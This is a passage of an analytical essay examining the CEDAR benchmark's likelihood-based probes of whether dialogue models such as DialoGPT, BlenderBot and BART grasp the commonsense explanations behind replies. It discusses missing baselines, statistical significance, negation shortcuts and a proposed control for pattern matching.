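Zhou and colleagues don't report P(R | H), the probability of the reply with no explanation at all. Without it, a positive ΔNLL is ambiguous, because it is the sum of two effects:

ΔNLL = [NLL(R | H) − NLL(R | H, E)] + [NLL(R | H, E′) − NLL(R | H)]

The first bracket is how much the valid explanation helps, and the second is how much the corrupted one harms. In the worked example, the NLL was 0.93 after E and 1.03 after E′. Very different stories fit those numbers, depending on what the NLL would have been without an explanation:

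| NLL with no explanation | Effect of E on NLL | Effect of E′ on NLL | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | −0.10 | 0 | The valid explanation helps, and the model ignores the corrupted one |
| 0.93 | 0 | +0.10 | The valid explanation adds nothing, and the corrupted one does harm |
| 0.80 | +0.13 | +0.23 | Both do harm, the corrupted one more |
| 1.20 | −0.27 | −0.17 | Both help, the valid one more |

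The inference probe counts all four equally as successes, though only the first and last involve a valid explanation that makes the reply easier to predict. The third is quite plausible for CEDAR because its explanations are so stiff.

The baseline would also help to interpret failures. If ΔNLL is close to zero and both scores match P(R | H), the model is not using the explanations. If both explanations make the reply much more probable by the same amount, the model is using something they share, such as the words "house" and "happy", and not the difference in their logic.

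Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, ran a test that included the missing condition, but they recorded a model's judgements, not its likelihoods. They gave a DeepSeek model a question, some evidence and a proposed answer, and asked whether the evidence supported the answer. Only the accompanying rationale varied. On 200 multi-step reasoning questions from the MuSiQue dataset, the model judged the answer supported 86.5 percent of the time with no rationale and 85.5 percent with the original one. The figure fell to 46.5 percent when they replaced a name, date or other key detail in the rationale.

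Good rationales did not help the model on average, so the whole gap between the last two figures came from the harm done by bad ones. The prompt also contributed to the size of the gap by telling the model to check the rationale. Without that instruction, the same kind of corruption changed 17.5 percent of the judgements, down from 41 percent.

Adding the original rationale changed the model's judgement on 14 percent of the questions, but the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Zhang and Wu also tried a harmless paraphrase of the rationale, which changed 4 percent of the judgements. Adding a paraphrase of E to the inference probe would show how much ΔNLL varies when only the wording changes.

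Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, built a measure on the comparison that CEDAR lacks. They studied dialogue systems that answer from a document, d, and scored each reply by log P(R | d, H) − log P(R | H), which is positive when the document makes the reply more probable. They tested the measure on replies that people had labelled according to whether the document fully supported them. Given one supported and one unsupported reply, it ranks the supported one higher about 91 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the best older measure they tried. The difference between the two log probabilities evidently carries information about how a reply relates to a text, at least when the text states the facts outright.

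*Dialogue Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Commonsense-aware Conversational Agents* (Chae, Song and colleagues, 2023) counts a rationale as helpful if P(R | rationale, H) divided by P(R | H) is above 0.95. Because the threshold is slightly below 1, a rationale can pass even if it makes the reply a little less probable.

Sensible extra text may not always help a model predict what follows. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) measures how much a model's plan for the next chapter of a novel reduces the per-token perplexity of the real chapter. In preliminary tests, before any training, the plans raised perplexity by an average of 0.06 percent.

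Adding P(R | H) would not isolate the effect of the explanation's information, because inserting a sentence also makes the input longer and separates the reply from the turn it answers. *RLPR* (2025), another method for training models to reason, takes an answer's probability with the reasoning and subtracts its probability without it, to remove the influence of the question and the answer's wording. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cautions that this subtraction controls for a baseline association but doesn't identify what the reasoning itself caused. Replacing the explanation with an irrelevant but well-formed sentence would be a fairer comparison than leaving it out.

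A second reply would also help, because a jumbled explanation may lower the probability of any ordinary sentence that follows it, and a test with one reply can't detect this. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) uses two contexts and two target sentences. In one example, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other, and the targets place the piano to Ali's right or left. Each target has to be more probable in the context that fits it, so a context that merely makes both targets less probable can't produce the right pattern. An equivalent for the house example would add a reply from a tenant who is dismayed by the sale, along with an explanation that fits it, and check that each reply is more probable after its own explanation.

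## What did the original dialogue models score?

Zhou and colleagues ran both probes on four existing models without further training: DialoGPT, BlenderBot and two sizes of BART. DialoGPT did best on the inference probe, but it favoured the valid explanation over a logically corrupted one in only about 61 percent of pairs. Two of the others did no better than guessing. The study also covered a knowledge-grounded model and fine-tuned versions of three of these four models.

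### Two ways of reading a conversation

DialoGPT is a left-to-right model, so it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built it on GPT-2's design and trained it on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit, about 1.8 billion words. They joined the turns of each conversation into one long text, so the model predicts a reply as a continuation of that text. CEDAR used the version with 345 million parameters.

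Human judges rated this version's replies close to human quality, and Zhang and colleagues thought it could handle common-sense questions to some extent. It answered correctly that the sun is bigger than the moon, but when they asked which animal has black and white stripes, it replied, "A black and white striped cat."

The other three are sequence-to-sequence models, which have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder represents each word of the input using the words both before and after it. The decoder then uses these representations to produce the output from left to right. In the inference probe, the input is the history and the explanation, and the output is the reply.

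In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to restore corrupted text. For the large version, they hid 30 percent of the tokens in each document, shuffled its sentences, and had the decoder reproduce the original. The training text came from news, books, stories and the web, so BART did not learn to reply to people. CEDAR tested BART-base, with 139 million parameters, and BART-large, with 406 million.

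BlenderBot is a chatbot that its developers fine-tuned on dialogues that call for personality, knowledge and empathy (*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, 2020). They built a version with 9.4 billion parameters, but CEDAR used a distilled version with 400 million, which was trained to imitate a larger model.

### Scores on the inference probe

Each range below covers the four dialogue datasets, and each average gives them equal weight.

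| | Logical corruptions: range | Average | Complete corruptions: range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT (left-to-right) | 0.57–0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.79 |
| BlenderBot (sequence-to-sequence) | 0.46–0.55 | 0.51 | 0.41–0.49 | 0.45 |
| BART-base (sequence-to-sequence) | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56 | 0.36–0.43 | 0.41 |
| BART-large (sequence-to-sequence) | 0.48–0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49–0.57 | 0.53 |

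DialoGPT's scores are what we would expect from a model that is more sensitive to bad grammar than to bad reasoning. Its mean ΔNLL was between 0.15 and 0.40 for complete corruptions, but never above 0.03 for logical ones. *Think Before You Speak* (Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) reprints the same scores to compare DialoGPT with a newer model, so its table isn't an independent replication.

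On complete corruptions, BlenderBot and BART-base both scored below 0.5 on every dataset, so they usually gave the human reply a higher probability after a jumble of words than after an intelligible explanation. The differences were tiny for BlenderBot, with a mean ΔNLL between −0.02 and −0.05, but large for BART-base. BART-base's mean on DailyDialog was −0.38, which would make a 15-token reply about 300 times as probable after the jumbled words.

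This probe scores only the reply, so a model that favours gibberish in this sense wouldn't necessarily write gibberish or rate it as a better explanation. We can't tell whether the jumbled sentence raised the reply's score or the valid one lowered it, because CEDAR has no score for the reply without an explanation.

BART-base also ranked the explanations in an unexpected order. On average, it gave the reply the highest probability after gibberish, a lower one after the valid explanation and the lowest after a grammatical but illogical one. Its mean ΔNLL for logical corruptions was positive on all four datasets, between 0.07 and 0.19. A model that followed the reasoning should rank the valid explanation first, and one sensitive only to grammar should rank gibberish last. BART-base did neither, so its logical-corruption score of 0.56 is hard to attribute to an understanding of the explanations.

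BART's training may explain part of this. The encoder regularly received damaged text while the decoder had to produce clean text, so damaged input didn't predict damaged output. This could mean that gibberish in the input has little effect on the model's output, but it doesn't explain why the gibberish scored higher.

Sankar and colleagues had also found that scrambling had small effects, but damaging the dialogue history rarely made the reply more probable. Their comparison was different because their undamaged text was an ordinary conversation with no inserted explanation.

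The knowledge-grounded model, which is also left-to-right, scored 0.76 to 0.81 on the same corruptions. These results don't establish that left-to-right models are better at detecting gibberish, because they also differ from the sequence-to-sequence models in their training, and CEDAR didn't test the effect of design alone.

### Is 0.64 any better than guessing?

Zhou and colleagues describe all the models' accuracy on logical corruptions as around 50 to 60 percent, close to random guessing. They conclude that the models don't understand the causal relation between explanation and reply. Whether the scores are close to guessing depends on how many pairs the models were tested on.

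If a model guesses on n independent pairs, its accuracy has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which measures how far the score typically strays from 0.5 by luck. With about 390 valid explanations per dataset, the standard error is about 0.025. DialoGPT's best score, 0.64, is about 5.5 standard errors above 0.5, too far for luck to be a credible explanation. Its lowest score, 0.57, is still 2.8 standard errors above 0.5.

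The calculation assumes that each explanation is an independent trial, but some dialogues supplied several valid explanations, which are not fully independent because they share the same history and reply. If a reply contains a word whose likelihood changes oddly when any text is inserted, the model may fail on all of that dialogue's explanations. Each explanation also has up to three logical corruptions. Treating these as separate trials would make the standard error smaller, but they share much of their wording, so counting each explanation once is safer.

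A stricter test treats the 390 explanations as only 200 independent trials, which raises the standard error to about 0.035. DialoGPT's 0.64 is still four standard errors above chance, but its 0.57 is only two. The 0.57 would be weak evidence by itself, but DialoGPT scored above 0.5 on all four datasets.

Pooling the datasets separates the models more clearly. With 1,560 explanations, the standard error is about 0.013. DialoGPT's average of 0.61 is more than eight standard errors above chance, and BART-base's 0.56 is more than four, so both have a real but weak tendency to favour the valid explanation. BlenderBot and BART-large both average 0.51, which is within one standard error of chance. Statistically, "near random" is a fair description of only these two models.

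These scores are weak. A model that recognised the valid explanation in 28 percent of pairs and guessed on the rest would score 0.64, since guessing would give it half of the remaining 72 percent. An average of 0.61 corresponds to recognising about 22 percent. Real models don't divide pairs so neatly into known and unknown, but the calculation shows that a model can get a statistically solid result and still fail on many pairs.

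The April 2021 version of the study suggests that DialoGPT's advantage came from cases where the corrupted explanation was negated. On the inference probe, it scored 0.72 in those cases but 0.49 when the corrupted explanation was incorrect, meaning the explanation gave a reason annotators had rejected. The April dataset had about 620 valid explanations, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

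In the house example, DialoGPT's results would mean that the reply tends to become less probable if the inserted sentence says that finding a buyer "does not cause" happiness, but that it makes no consistent difference whether the stated reason is finding a buyer or being in a house. The score for negated explanations could reflect some grasp of negation, or a simpler association in which "not" shortly before "I am so happy" makes a happy reply less likely. The incorrect explanations test more directly whether the model connects the reply with its actual reason, and DialoGPT scored at about chance level on them.

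### Which corruptions fool the models on the attribution probe?

The attribution probe puts "Why?" after the reply and scores the explanation itself. Most of the models were much better at rejecting gibberish on this probe than on the inference probe. Against complete corruptions, DialoGPT scored at least 0.91 on every dataset, BART-large at least 0.88 and BlenderBot at least 0.83. DialoGPT's mean ΔNLL was between 1.60 and 2.36, several times larger than on the inference probe. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is to be expected of models trained to produce natural sentences. BART-base was the exception, scoring between 0.50 and 0.52.

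The models scored much lower against logical corruptions. BlenderBot did best, at 0.58 to 0.60, while DialoGPT scored 0.46 to 0.49, BART-base 0.39 to 0.44, and BART-large 0.40 to 0.42. Zhou and colleagues again write that all models had an accuracy of around 50 to 60 percent, but of these four, only BlenderBot scored in that range.

The difference matters because a score well below 0.5 isn't a failure to tell two things apart. With 390 explanations, 0.40 is about four standard errors below chance. Both BART models distinguished valid explanations from corrupted ones fairly reliably, and gave the higher probability to the wrong one. A breakdown of the same results, averaged over the four datasets, shows which corruption was responsible:

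| | Swapped | Negated | Incorrect | Shuffled | Dropped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| BlenderBot | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| BART-base | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| BART-large | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Negation accounts for nearly all of the below-chance results. BART-large gave the negated explanation a higher probability than the valid one in 81 percent of pairs. If we leave out negation and average the swapped and incorrect columns, all four models score between 0.50 and 0.56.

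Zhou and colleagues interpret the negation scores as a sign of possible bias in DialoGPT and BART. The scoring method may contribute to this apparent bias, since the extra words in a negated explanation can improve its per-token average. But BlenderBot scored 0.67 on the same sentences, so the extra words don't help every model equally.

DialoGPT's April results depended heavily on the choice of probe. On negated explanations, it scored 0.34 in the attribution probe, close to the 0.31 it later scored on the larger dataset, but 0.72 in the inference probe. The most likely interpretation is that DialoGPT finds the negated wording easier to predict, whatever the reply. The attribution score alone might suggest that it gets negation backwards, but the inference score, which always concerns the same reply, is evidence against this.

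BART-base's overall score against complete corruptions was 0.51, close to chance, but it scored 0.83 on explanations with dropped words and only about 0.35 on shuffled and reversed ones. In roughly two-thirds of the shuffled and reversed cases, it gave the disordered words a higher probability than the same words in a sensible order. The test was probably so far from BART-base's usual task that its probabilities are a poor measure of its grasp of any kind of explanation.

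Dropping words was the hardest complete corruption for DialoGPT and BlenderBot, probably because it sometimes does little damage.

### Did the larger model do better?

BART-large has about three times as many parameters as BART-base, and Zhou and colleagues used the pair to test whether size helps. Averaged over the datasets, the accuracies were:

| | BART-base | BART-large |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, logical corruptions | 0.56 | 0.51 |
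| Inference, complete corruptions | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Attribution, logical corruptions | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Attribution, complete corruptions | 0.51 | 0.91 |

They conclude that size makes little difference except in the last row, and so isn't the key to understanding explanations. This holds for logical corruptions, where the larger model was slightly worse on one probe and level on the other. But the second row also changes substantially. On the inference probe, BART-base usually favoured gibberish, while BART-large slightly favoured the valid explanation. The larger model seems to have become more sensitive to whether a sentence is well formed, but not to its logic.

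This comparison covers only two models from one family, which was not originally trained on conversation. DialoGPT is smaller than BART-large but beat it on every dataset in the inference probe, so training can matter more than a size difference like this one. A threefold increase in size is also too small to show what happens as models become much larger.

### How well did people do?

Zhou and colleagues also gave people a sample of the pairs. People scored 1.0 on logical corruptions in three datasets and 0.9 in MuTual, the dataset designed to require reasoning from earlier turns. They scored 1.0 on complete corruptions in every dataset.

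The sample was small, with 60 dialogues (5 percent of the total). Each dataset had about 15 of these, with perhaps 20 valid explanations among them. Someone whose true accuracy was 0.86 would have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 20 right, so a perfect score on one dataset doesn't show that people almost never make mistakes.

The selection of the explanations also favoured people. Every valid explanation had passed the annotators' check and every "incorrect" one had failed it, so choosing between them largely repeats a judgement that people had already made. The sample therefore shows that the pairs are clear to human readers, but it is weaker evidence of how well people would do on explanations that annotators had disputed.

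People also did a different task, since they could compare two explanations directly, while the inference probe measures a change in the probability of a reply. The human scores are identical for both probes, as we would expect if people picked the explanation that made more sense. These scores are a useful check on the dataset, but they are more comparable to how often a model picks the better explanation when asked than to how often its reply probabilities move in the right direction.

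## Do knowledge-grounded or fine-tuned models do better?

DialoGPT, BlenderBot and BART had not been trained on input that combines a conversation with an explanation. The inference probe inserts a stiff sentence such as "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy" just before the reply, where the input would normally contain another turn or nothing. A low score might therefore mean only that the input was unfamiliar. That sentence might also confuse a person in the middle of a chat, even if they understood the house sale.

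DialoGPT's results address part of this objection. On the inference probe, it gave the reply a higher probability after the valid explanation than after a jumbled one in about 79 percent of pairs, so the inserted sentence does affect the reply's probability. But a model can be sensitive to word order without having learned that the inserted sentence gives a reason for the reply. Training might teach it that, and Zhou and colleagues looked at training on factual knowledge sentences, on more conversations, and on the explanations themselves.

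### A model with a slot for outside knowledge

A knowledge-grounded model is trained to generate a response from the dialogue history and a sentence of outside knowledge. The one in CEDAR is a version of GPT-2 trained on the Topical-Chat dataset, and Zhou and colleagues put the explanation in place of the knowledge sentence. If the only problem were that models had no place in their input for such a sentence, this model should do better than DialoGPT.

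| Accuracy across the four datasets | DialoGPT | Knowledge-grounded GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, logical corruptions | 0.57–0.64 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Inference, complete corruptions | 0.71–0.87 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Attribution, logical corruptions | 0.46–0.49 | 0.55–0.57 |

DialoGPT does better than the knowledge-grounded model on logical corruptions, although Zhou and colleagues describe the two as similar. DialoGPT averages 0.61 on the inference probe there, while the knowledge-grounded model is at chance on every dataset, with a mean ΔNLL that rounds to zero. With 1,560 valid explanations, this gap of 0.11 is about six standard errors. The two models are similar on complete corruptions, where both average about 0.79.

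On the attribution probe, by contrast, the knowledge-grounded model does better. DialoGPT's average there is lowered by its bias toward negated explanations. Without them it would score about 0.56, much like the other model, which may simply lack that bias. The inference probe is still the fairer test of the objection, because it is the only one that puts the explanation in the knowledge slot.

In *Think Before You Speak*, Zhou and colleagues report inference scores for a second knowledge-grounded system, in which a classifier picks facts from ConceptNet and passes them to DialoGPT. All 16 scores match those of the Topical-Chat model to the last digit. Two different models would hardly agree that closely, so the row is most likely a copy of the Topical-Chat results under another name, which would leave evidence from only one knowledge-grounded model.

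### Does practice with facts prepare a model for reasons?

Topical-Chat is a 2019 dataset of about 11,000 conversations between pairs of crowd workers. In *Topical-Chat*, Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2023) describe giving each worker something to read and asking the pair to chat about it. The reading came from Wikipedia introductions, *Washington Post* articles and fun facts from Reddit, and covered 300 popular subjects in areas such as sport, music and politics. In one conversation, a worker says the earth will have no helium left by the end of the century and wonders whether a lab could make more.

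The Topical-Chat worker reads a fact about helium and then talks about it, so the reply states what is in the knowledge sentence. A CEDAR explanation, like the one in the house example, is supposed to supply what the reply leaves out. A model trained on Topical-Chat learns that the content of the knowledge slot tends to appear in the next turn, which is close to the opposite of how implicit common sense works.

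The way researchers match sentences to replies strengthens this lesson. The workers recorded which section of their reading they had used, but not which sentence. *Policy-Driven Neural Response Generation for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems* (2020) therefore assigns a sentence to each turn based on their similarity. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues similarly gave their own models the sentence from the reading that best matched the true reply, using a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight.

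A model trained on such pairs could do well by reusing phrases from the slot. If CEDAR's model does this, we would expect roughly the inference scores it got. Swapping or negating an explanation leaves its phrases almost intact, and an incorrect explanation often still ends with "I am so happy", so these changes would have little effect. Shuffling breaks up the phrases, so it would have a large effect. This is only a hypothesis, and a general sensitivity to grammar would also explain the high scores against gibberish. But it is a reason to expect that this kind of training would not help with logical corruptions.

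The original Topical-Chat models also made limited use of their knowledge. Human judges rated how effectively each reply used the supplied sentence, from 0 to 3. Replies by people averaged 1.92, while those of the two knowledge-grounded models averaged 0.63 and 0.80. The models had only two layers each. Adding knowledge made the human replies less probable, raising perplexity on conversations about familiar subjects from 29.8 to 33.8, even though the researchers had used the true reply to choose the sentence. It did increase the word overlap between the models' replies and the human ones, from a score of 0.16 to 0.22.

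### Do later grounded models use what they are given?

Strong dialogue models have not always needed to be given relevant facts to do well. In a 2020–21 competition on Topical-Chat, a team entered two versions of its PLATO-2 dialogue model, one that received the relevant facts and one that did not. *A Unified Pre-training Framework for Conversational AI* (2021) reports that both versions tied for first place with a third system when people judged 100 samples. The model had probably learned enough facts in training to chat about popular subjects without being given any.

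Models can use a supplied sentence for a superficial reason, such as its position in the input. *Position Matters! Empirical Study of Order Effect in Knowledge-grounded Dialogue* (2023) used a classifier to judge how far replies followed from each of several knowledge sentences. A GPT model's replies followed from the last sentence much more than from the first, while GPT-2 showed a very different pattern. *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model* (2022) also notes that knowledge-grounded models make many errors even when given the correct document.

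More recent chat models clearly respond to supplied knowledge, but often by repeating it. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) gives the example of a basketball fan who asks whether the chatbot knew that Stephen Curry has a brother. The supplied text mentions a 2021 shooting record and a 2024 trade. One reply recites both facts nearly word for word and ignores the question's friendly tone. Another also calls Seth Curry the older brother, which the supplied text doesn't support.

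Their method makes use of the comparison that CEDAR leaves out, between probabilities with and without the extra text. For each possible next token, given a history H and a piece of knowledge k, they compute a score proportional to

P(token | H) × [P(token | H, k) / P(token | H)]^α

If α is 0, the knowledge has no effect, and if α is 1, the result is the model's ordinary probability given the knowledge. An older technique, context-aware decoding, exaggerates the effect of the knowledge. With Llama-2-7B-chat on FaithDial, a dataset of conversations based on Wikipedia, context-aware decoding raised all three automatic measures of faithfulness and lowered all three measures of expressiveness, compared with always picking the most probable token. One faithfulness score rose from 86.9 to 90.4.

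Yang and colleagues instead let α vary from token to token, giving the knowledge more weight when the two sets of probabilities disagree. They then rerank the leading candidates to favour tokens closely related to the knowledge. Faithfulness rose about as much as with the older technique, without an overall loss of expressiveness. These models' token probabilities do contain information about the knowledge, and how much of it reaches the reply depends partly on how the tokens are chosen.

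*Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025) gives some support to the objection about unfamiliar input. Existing methods that retrieve knowledge and add it to the input did poorly on a dataset of specialised biomedical dialogues. The paper suggests this is because they hadn't been optimised to use the retrieved material. A system trained to compress and integrate that material did better. Greater general ability may not remove the problem. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), which isn't specific to dialogue, divides a model's answers into small pieces of information and traces each to the supplied text or to the model's existing knowledge. It found that reasoning models use the supplied text even less than other models do.

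Training can also make a model appear to use its sources. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, Pandya (2026) trained six models of 250 million to 7 billion parameters to reply from numbered passages and cite them. Before any of this training, the smallest model scored 0.96 out of 1 for correct citations in English, although its replies shared almost no wording with the reference replies. After training on English dialogues, it scored 0.98 for citations and had a measured hallucination rate of zero, but it scored only 0.12 on an automatic measure of consistency with the passages.

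LLaMA-3.2-1B showed the reverse pattern. After the same stage, its measured hallucination rate in English fell from 81 percent to zero, and it stopped citing anything. Its consistency score was 0.29, more than double that of the model with nearly perfect citations. Pandya points out that a model can cite the right passage without basing its reply on it.

In Pandya's experiments, a three-billion-parameter model trained on English dialogues had an average NLL of 1.64 on human replies, better than the 1.78 and 1.92 of two smaller models from the same family. But when it had to generate its own replies, it produced an empty string for every test example. It assigned reasonable probabilities to the words of a human reply once the reply had started, but its own replies ended before the first word. A good NLL, or a good probe score based on NLL, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use the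 knowledge in its own replies.

### Fine-tuning on more conversations

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned DialoGPT, BART-base and BART-large on conversations of the same kinds as those in the test (in-domain dialogues). This addresses a slightly different concern, that everyday conversation itself might have been unfamiliar to the models, since neither DialoGPT nor BART had been trained mainly on it.

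After fine-tuning on in-domain data, DialoGPT's accuracy on the inference probe against logical corruptions fell to between 0.39 and 0.50. The lowest score is more than four standard errors below chance, so on at least one dataset the fine-tuned model usually gave the reply a higher probability after the illogical explanation. BART-base scored 0.58 to 0.60, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 before fine-tuning, and BART-large's results were mixed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on in-domain data does not lead models to understand the common sense behind replies.

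DialoGPT's earlier advantage came mostly from negated explanations, but losing that advantage can't explain the whole fall. If its score on negated explanations had dropped to chance and its other two scores had stayed at their April levels, the average would still be 0.53. Fine-tuning must have reversed some preferences as well as weakening them.

Speakers leave their reasons unsaid, so training on thousands more dialogues doesn't teach a model to use a stated reason, and it may make an inserted explanation look even more out of place. This comparison therefore doesn't really answer the objection about unfamiliar input.

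Zhou and colleagues trained a version of DialoGPT on the same four kinds of dialogue, with common-sense statements inserted between the turns. It scored 0.56 to 0.61 on logical corruptions and 0.86 to 0.89 on complete ones. Its mean ΔNLL for complete corruptions was between 1.14 and 1.47, compared with at most 0.40 for the original DialoGPT. The training evidently made the inserted statement affect the reply far more, but the model was no better than the original at telling good logic from bad. Unfamiliar input therefore can't fully explain the low scores on logical corruptions.

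### Fine-tuning on the explanations themselves

The most direct remedy is to train a model on the explanations. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BART-base on half of the verified explanations (about 780) and tested it on the rest. The model was about 60 percent accurate on both probes.

This is a separate model from the fine-tuned BART-base described above. The published table labels the earlier model "-ft", which could describe either one, but their scores distinguish them. The model in the table scores only 0.36 to 0.37 on the attribution probe, far below the 60 percent of the model trained on explanations. A chart of the in-domain results also covers the same three models as the "-ft" rows.

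On the inference probe, 60 percent is barely an improvement. BART-base averaged 0.56 without fine-tuning and 0.58 to 0.60 after fine-tuning on conversations that contained no explanations. The gain on the attribution probe is large, from 0.42 to about 0.60, but a model could achieve it without reasoning. Valid explanations always use "causes", "motivates" or "enables", and never a negated connective. A model trained only on valid explanations can learn that "does not cause" is unlikely, and will then reject every negated explanation regardless of the dialogue.

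That lesson alone could produce the whole gain. If BART-base's score for negated explanations rose from 0.24 to 0.79 and nothing else changed, its average would be 0.60.

The other logical corruptions offer shortcuts too:

| Corruption | Pattern in the valid explanations | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Negated | The connective is never negated | To expect "causes" and not "does not cause" |
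| Swapped | The part after the connective usually repeats or rephrases some of the reply | To expect the reply's words at the end |
| Incorrect | About 10 percent concern a location, compared with 24 percent of rejected candidates | To distrust sentences such as "I am in a house" |

CEDAR's annotation instructions describe the second pattern, telling workers that a relevant explanation will normally end with part of the reply or a rephrasing of it.

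Shortcuts of this kind have misled researchers before. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a task in which a model chooses the unstated assumption behind an argument. One example argument is that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT, then among the best language models, got up to 77 percent right, three points below people without training in the task.

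Niven and Kao found that the word "not" often indicated the correct answer. It appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64 percent of the examples, and that assumption was correct 61 percent of the time. When they trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, it still reached 71 percent accuracy. They then added a copy of each example with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that every assumption was right once and wrong once. BERT's best score fell to 53 percent.

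### A control for pattern matching

CEDAR could use both ideas. For the attribution probe, the simplest check is to score the explanations with the dialogue removed. If the fine-tuned BART-base still scores the valid one higher about 60 percent of the time, the dialogue isn't contributing to the result.

A fuller control would change the training as well as the test:

1. Divide the data by dialogue, so that explanations of the same reply never appear in both halves.
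2. Fine-tune one copy of BART-base on explanations paired with their own dialogues.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on the same explanations, randomly reassigned to other dialogues. This copy can learn what explanations look like but not how they relate to replies.
4. Test both copies on mirrored examples, in which each explanation fits one reply and clashes with another.

In the house example, the tenant who is dismayed by the sale could supply the second reply:

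| Reply | "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy" | "I found a buyer for the house does not cause I am so happy" |
|---|---|---|
| The owner: "I'm so happy" | Fits | Clashes |
| The tenant: "Oh no, now I'll have to move" | Clashes | Fits |

The negated sentence hardly explains the tenant's reply but is at least consistent with it. A model that always prefers "causes" is right about the owner and wrong about the tenant, so it scores 0.5. Both sentences mention the same things, so matching the topic doesn't help. If the first copy reached 0.60 on these examples and the second stayed at 0.5, the training would have taught the first copy something about how explanations relate to replies.

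This would take more work than CEDAR's rule-based corruptions. In Niven and Kao's dataset, the wrong assumption already supported the opposite claim, so negating the claim was enough. For CEDAR, people would have to write a new reply for each test example. Some of those replies would also need to be cheerful and fit a negated explanation, so that a model couldn't pass by associating "not" with gloomy replies. For example, a speaker might be relaxed about losing a house because they never liked it.

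## Could a model grasp the explanation and still fail?

A control for pattern matching detects models that pass without reasoning, but a model could also understand why a reply makes sense and still fail. A low score on the inference probe is evidence against understanding only if a model that understood would have scored higher. Zhou and colleagues assume this in the April 2021 version of CEDAR. They argue that if models struggle to tell a plausible explanation from an implausible one, we at least know that they don't comprehend why the reply makes sense.

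To pass the test on the house example, a model must give the reply a higher probability after the valid explanation than after every corrupted one. The assumption that any model that understands the example must pass may be wrong. Even an ideal reader, who knows what any adult knows about selling a house and assigns probabilities without error, would barely pass on several of the pairs and could fail on some.

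### A reader who already knows

By the time the second friend replies, a lucky day and a buyer for the house have already come up in the dialogue. An ideal reader has probably worked out that the second friend is the seller, so the explanation "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy" gives this reader no new information.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the reply has a probability of 0.02 if the speaker is a pleased seller and 0.0005 otherwise. Suppose also that the explanation makes any reader 99 percent sure that the speaker is a pleased seller.

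| Confidence before the explanation | P(R given H) | P(R given H and E) | Gain per token, for a reply of 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0103 | 0.0198 | 0.044 |
| 95% | 0.0190 | 0.0198 | 0.003 |

The reader who understood the conversation better gains about a sixteenth as much from the explanation.

Because E helps so little, the result depends on how much E′ hurts. The swapped explanation repeats the same two facts, and the incorrect one adds only that the speaker is in a house. Of the logical corruptions, only the negated one conflicts with anything the reader believes. An ideal reader might therefore do well on negated pairs and score close to chance on the other two kinds. DialoGPT's April scores on the inference probe roughly fit this pattern, with 0.72 for negated, 0.60 for swapped and 0.49 for incorrect explanations.

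That resemblance is no reason to think DialoGPT was an ideal reader. Researchers could test the redundancy argument. A model that has already inferred the link should give the happy reply nearly the same probability with and without the valid explanation, and should give a dismayed reply a much lower probability. CEDAR includes neither measurement, so redundancy remains only a possible reason for a low score.

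The explanation can also make the reply redundant. It already contains "I am so happy", and by Grice's maxim a speaker has little reason to say it again. On that view, a valid explanation might lower the reply's probability.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested a theory built on the same maxim. Someone who has said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat", because the first sentence entails the second: if the first is true, the second must be too. If speakers always avoided such redundancy, entailed sentences would be improbable continuations. But on general collections of sentence pairs, models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 tended to assign entailed sentences higher probabilities than others. The original theory did hold for pairs that depended on words such as "and" and "or".

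The redundancy in people's writing suggests why. Merrill and colleagues found that sentences entailed by the five before them made up between 0.24 percent of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88 percent in a collection of news articles. Writers who always avoided redundancy would produce a few in 100,000 at most. About 44 percent of the redundant sentences were repetitions, as when an angry reviewer who has complained of a lemon in a beer adds, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36 percent were summaries or conclusions, which people state at the end of an explanation even though the listener could work them out.

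This is a good answer to the worry about repeating "I am so happy". It doesn't settle the earlier worry, because Merrill and colleagues measured how probable a redundant sentence is, not how it affects the next sentence.

### Words that the explanation and the reply share

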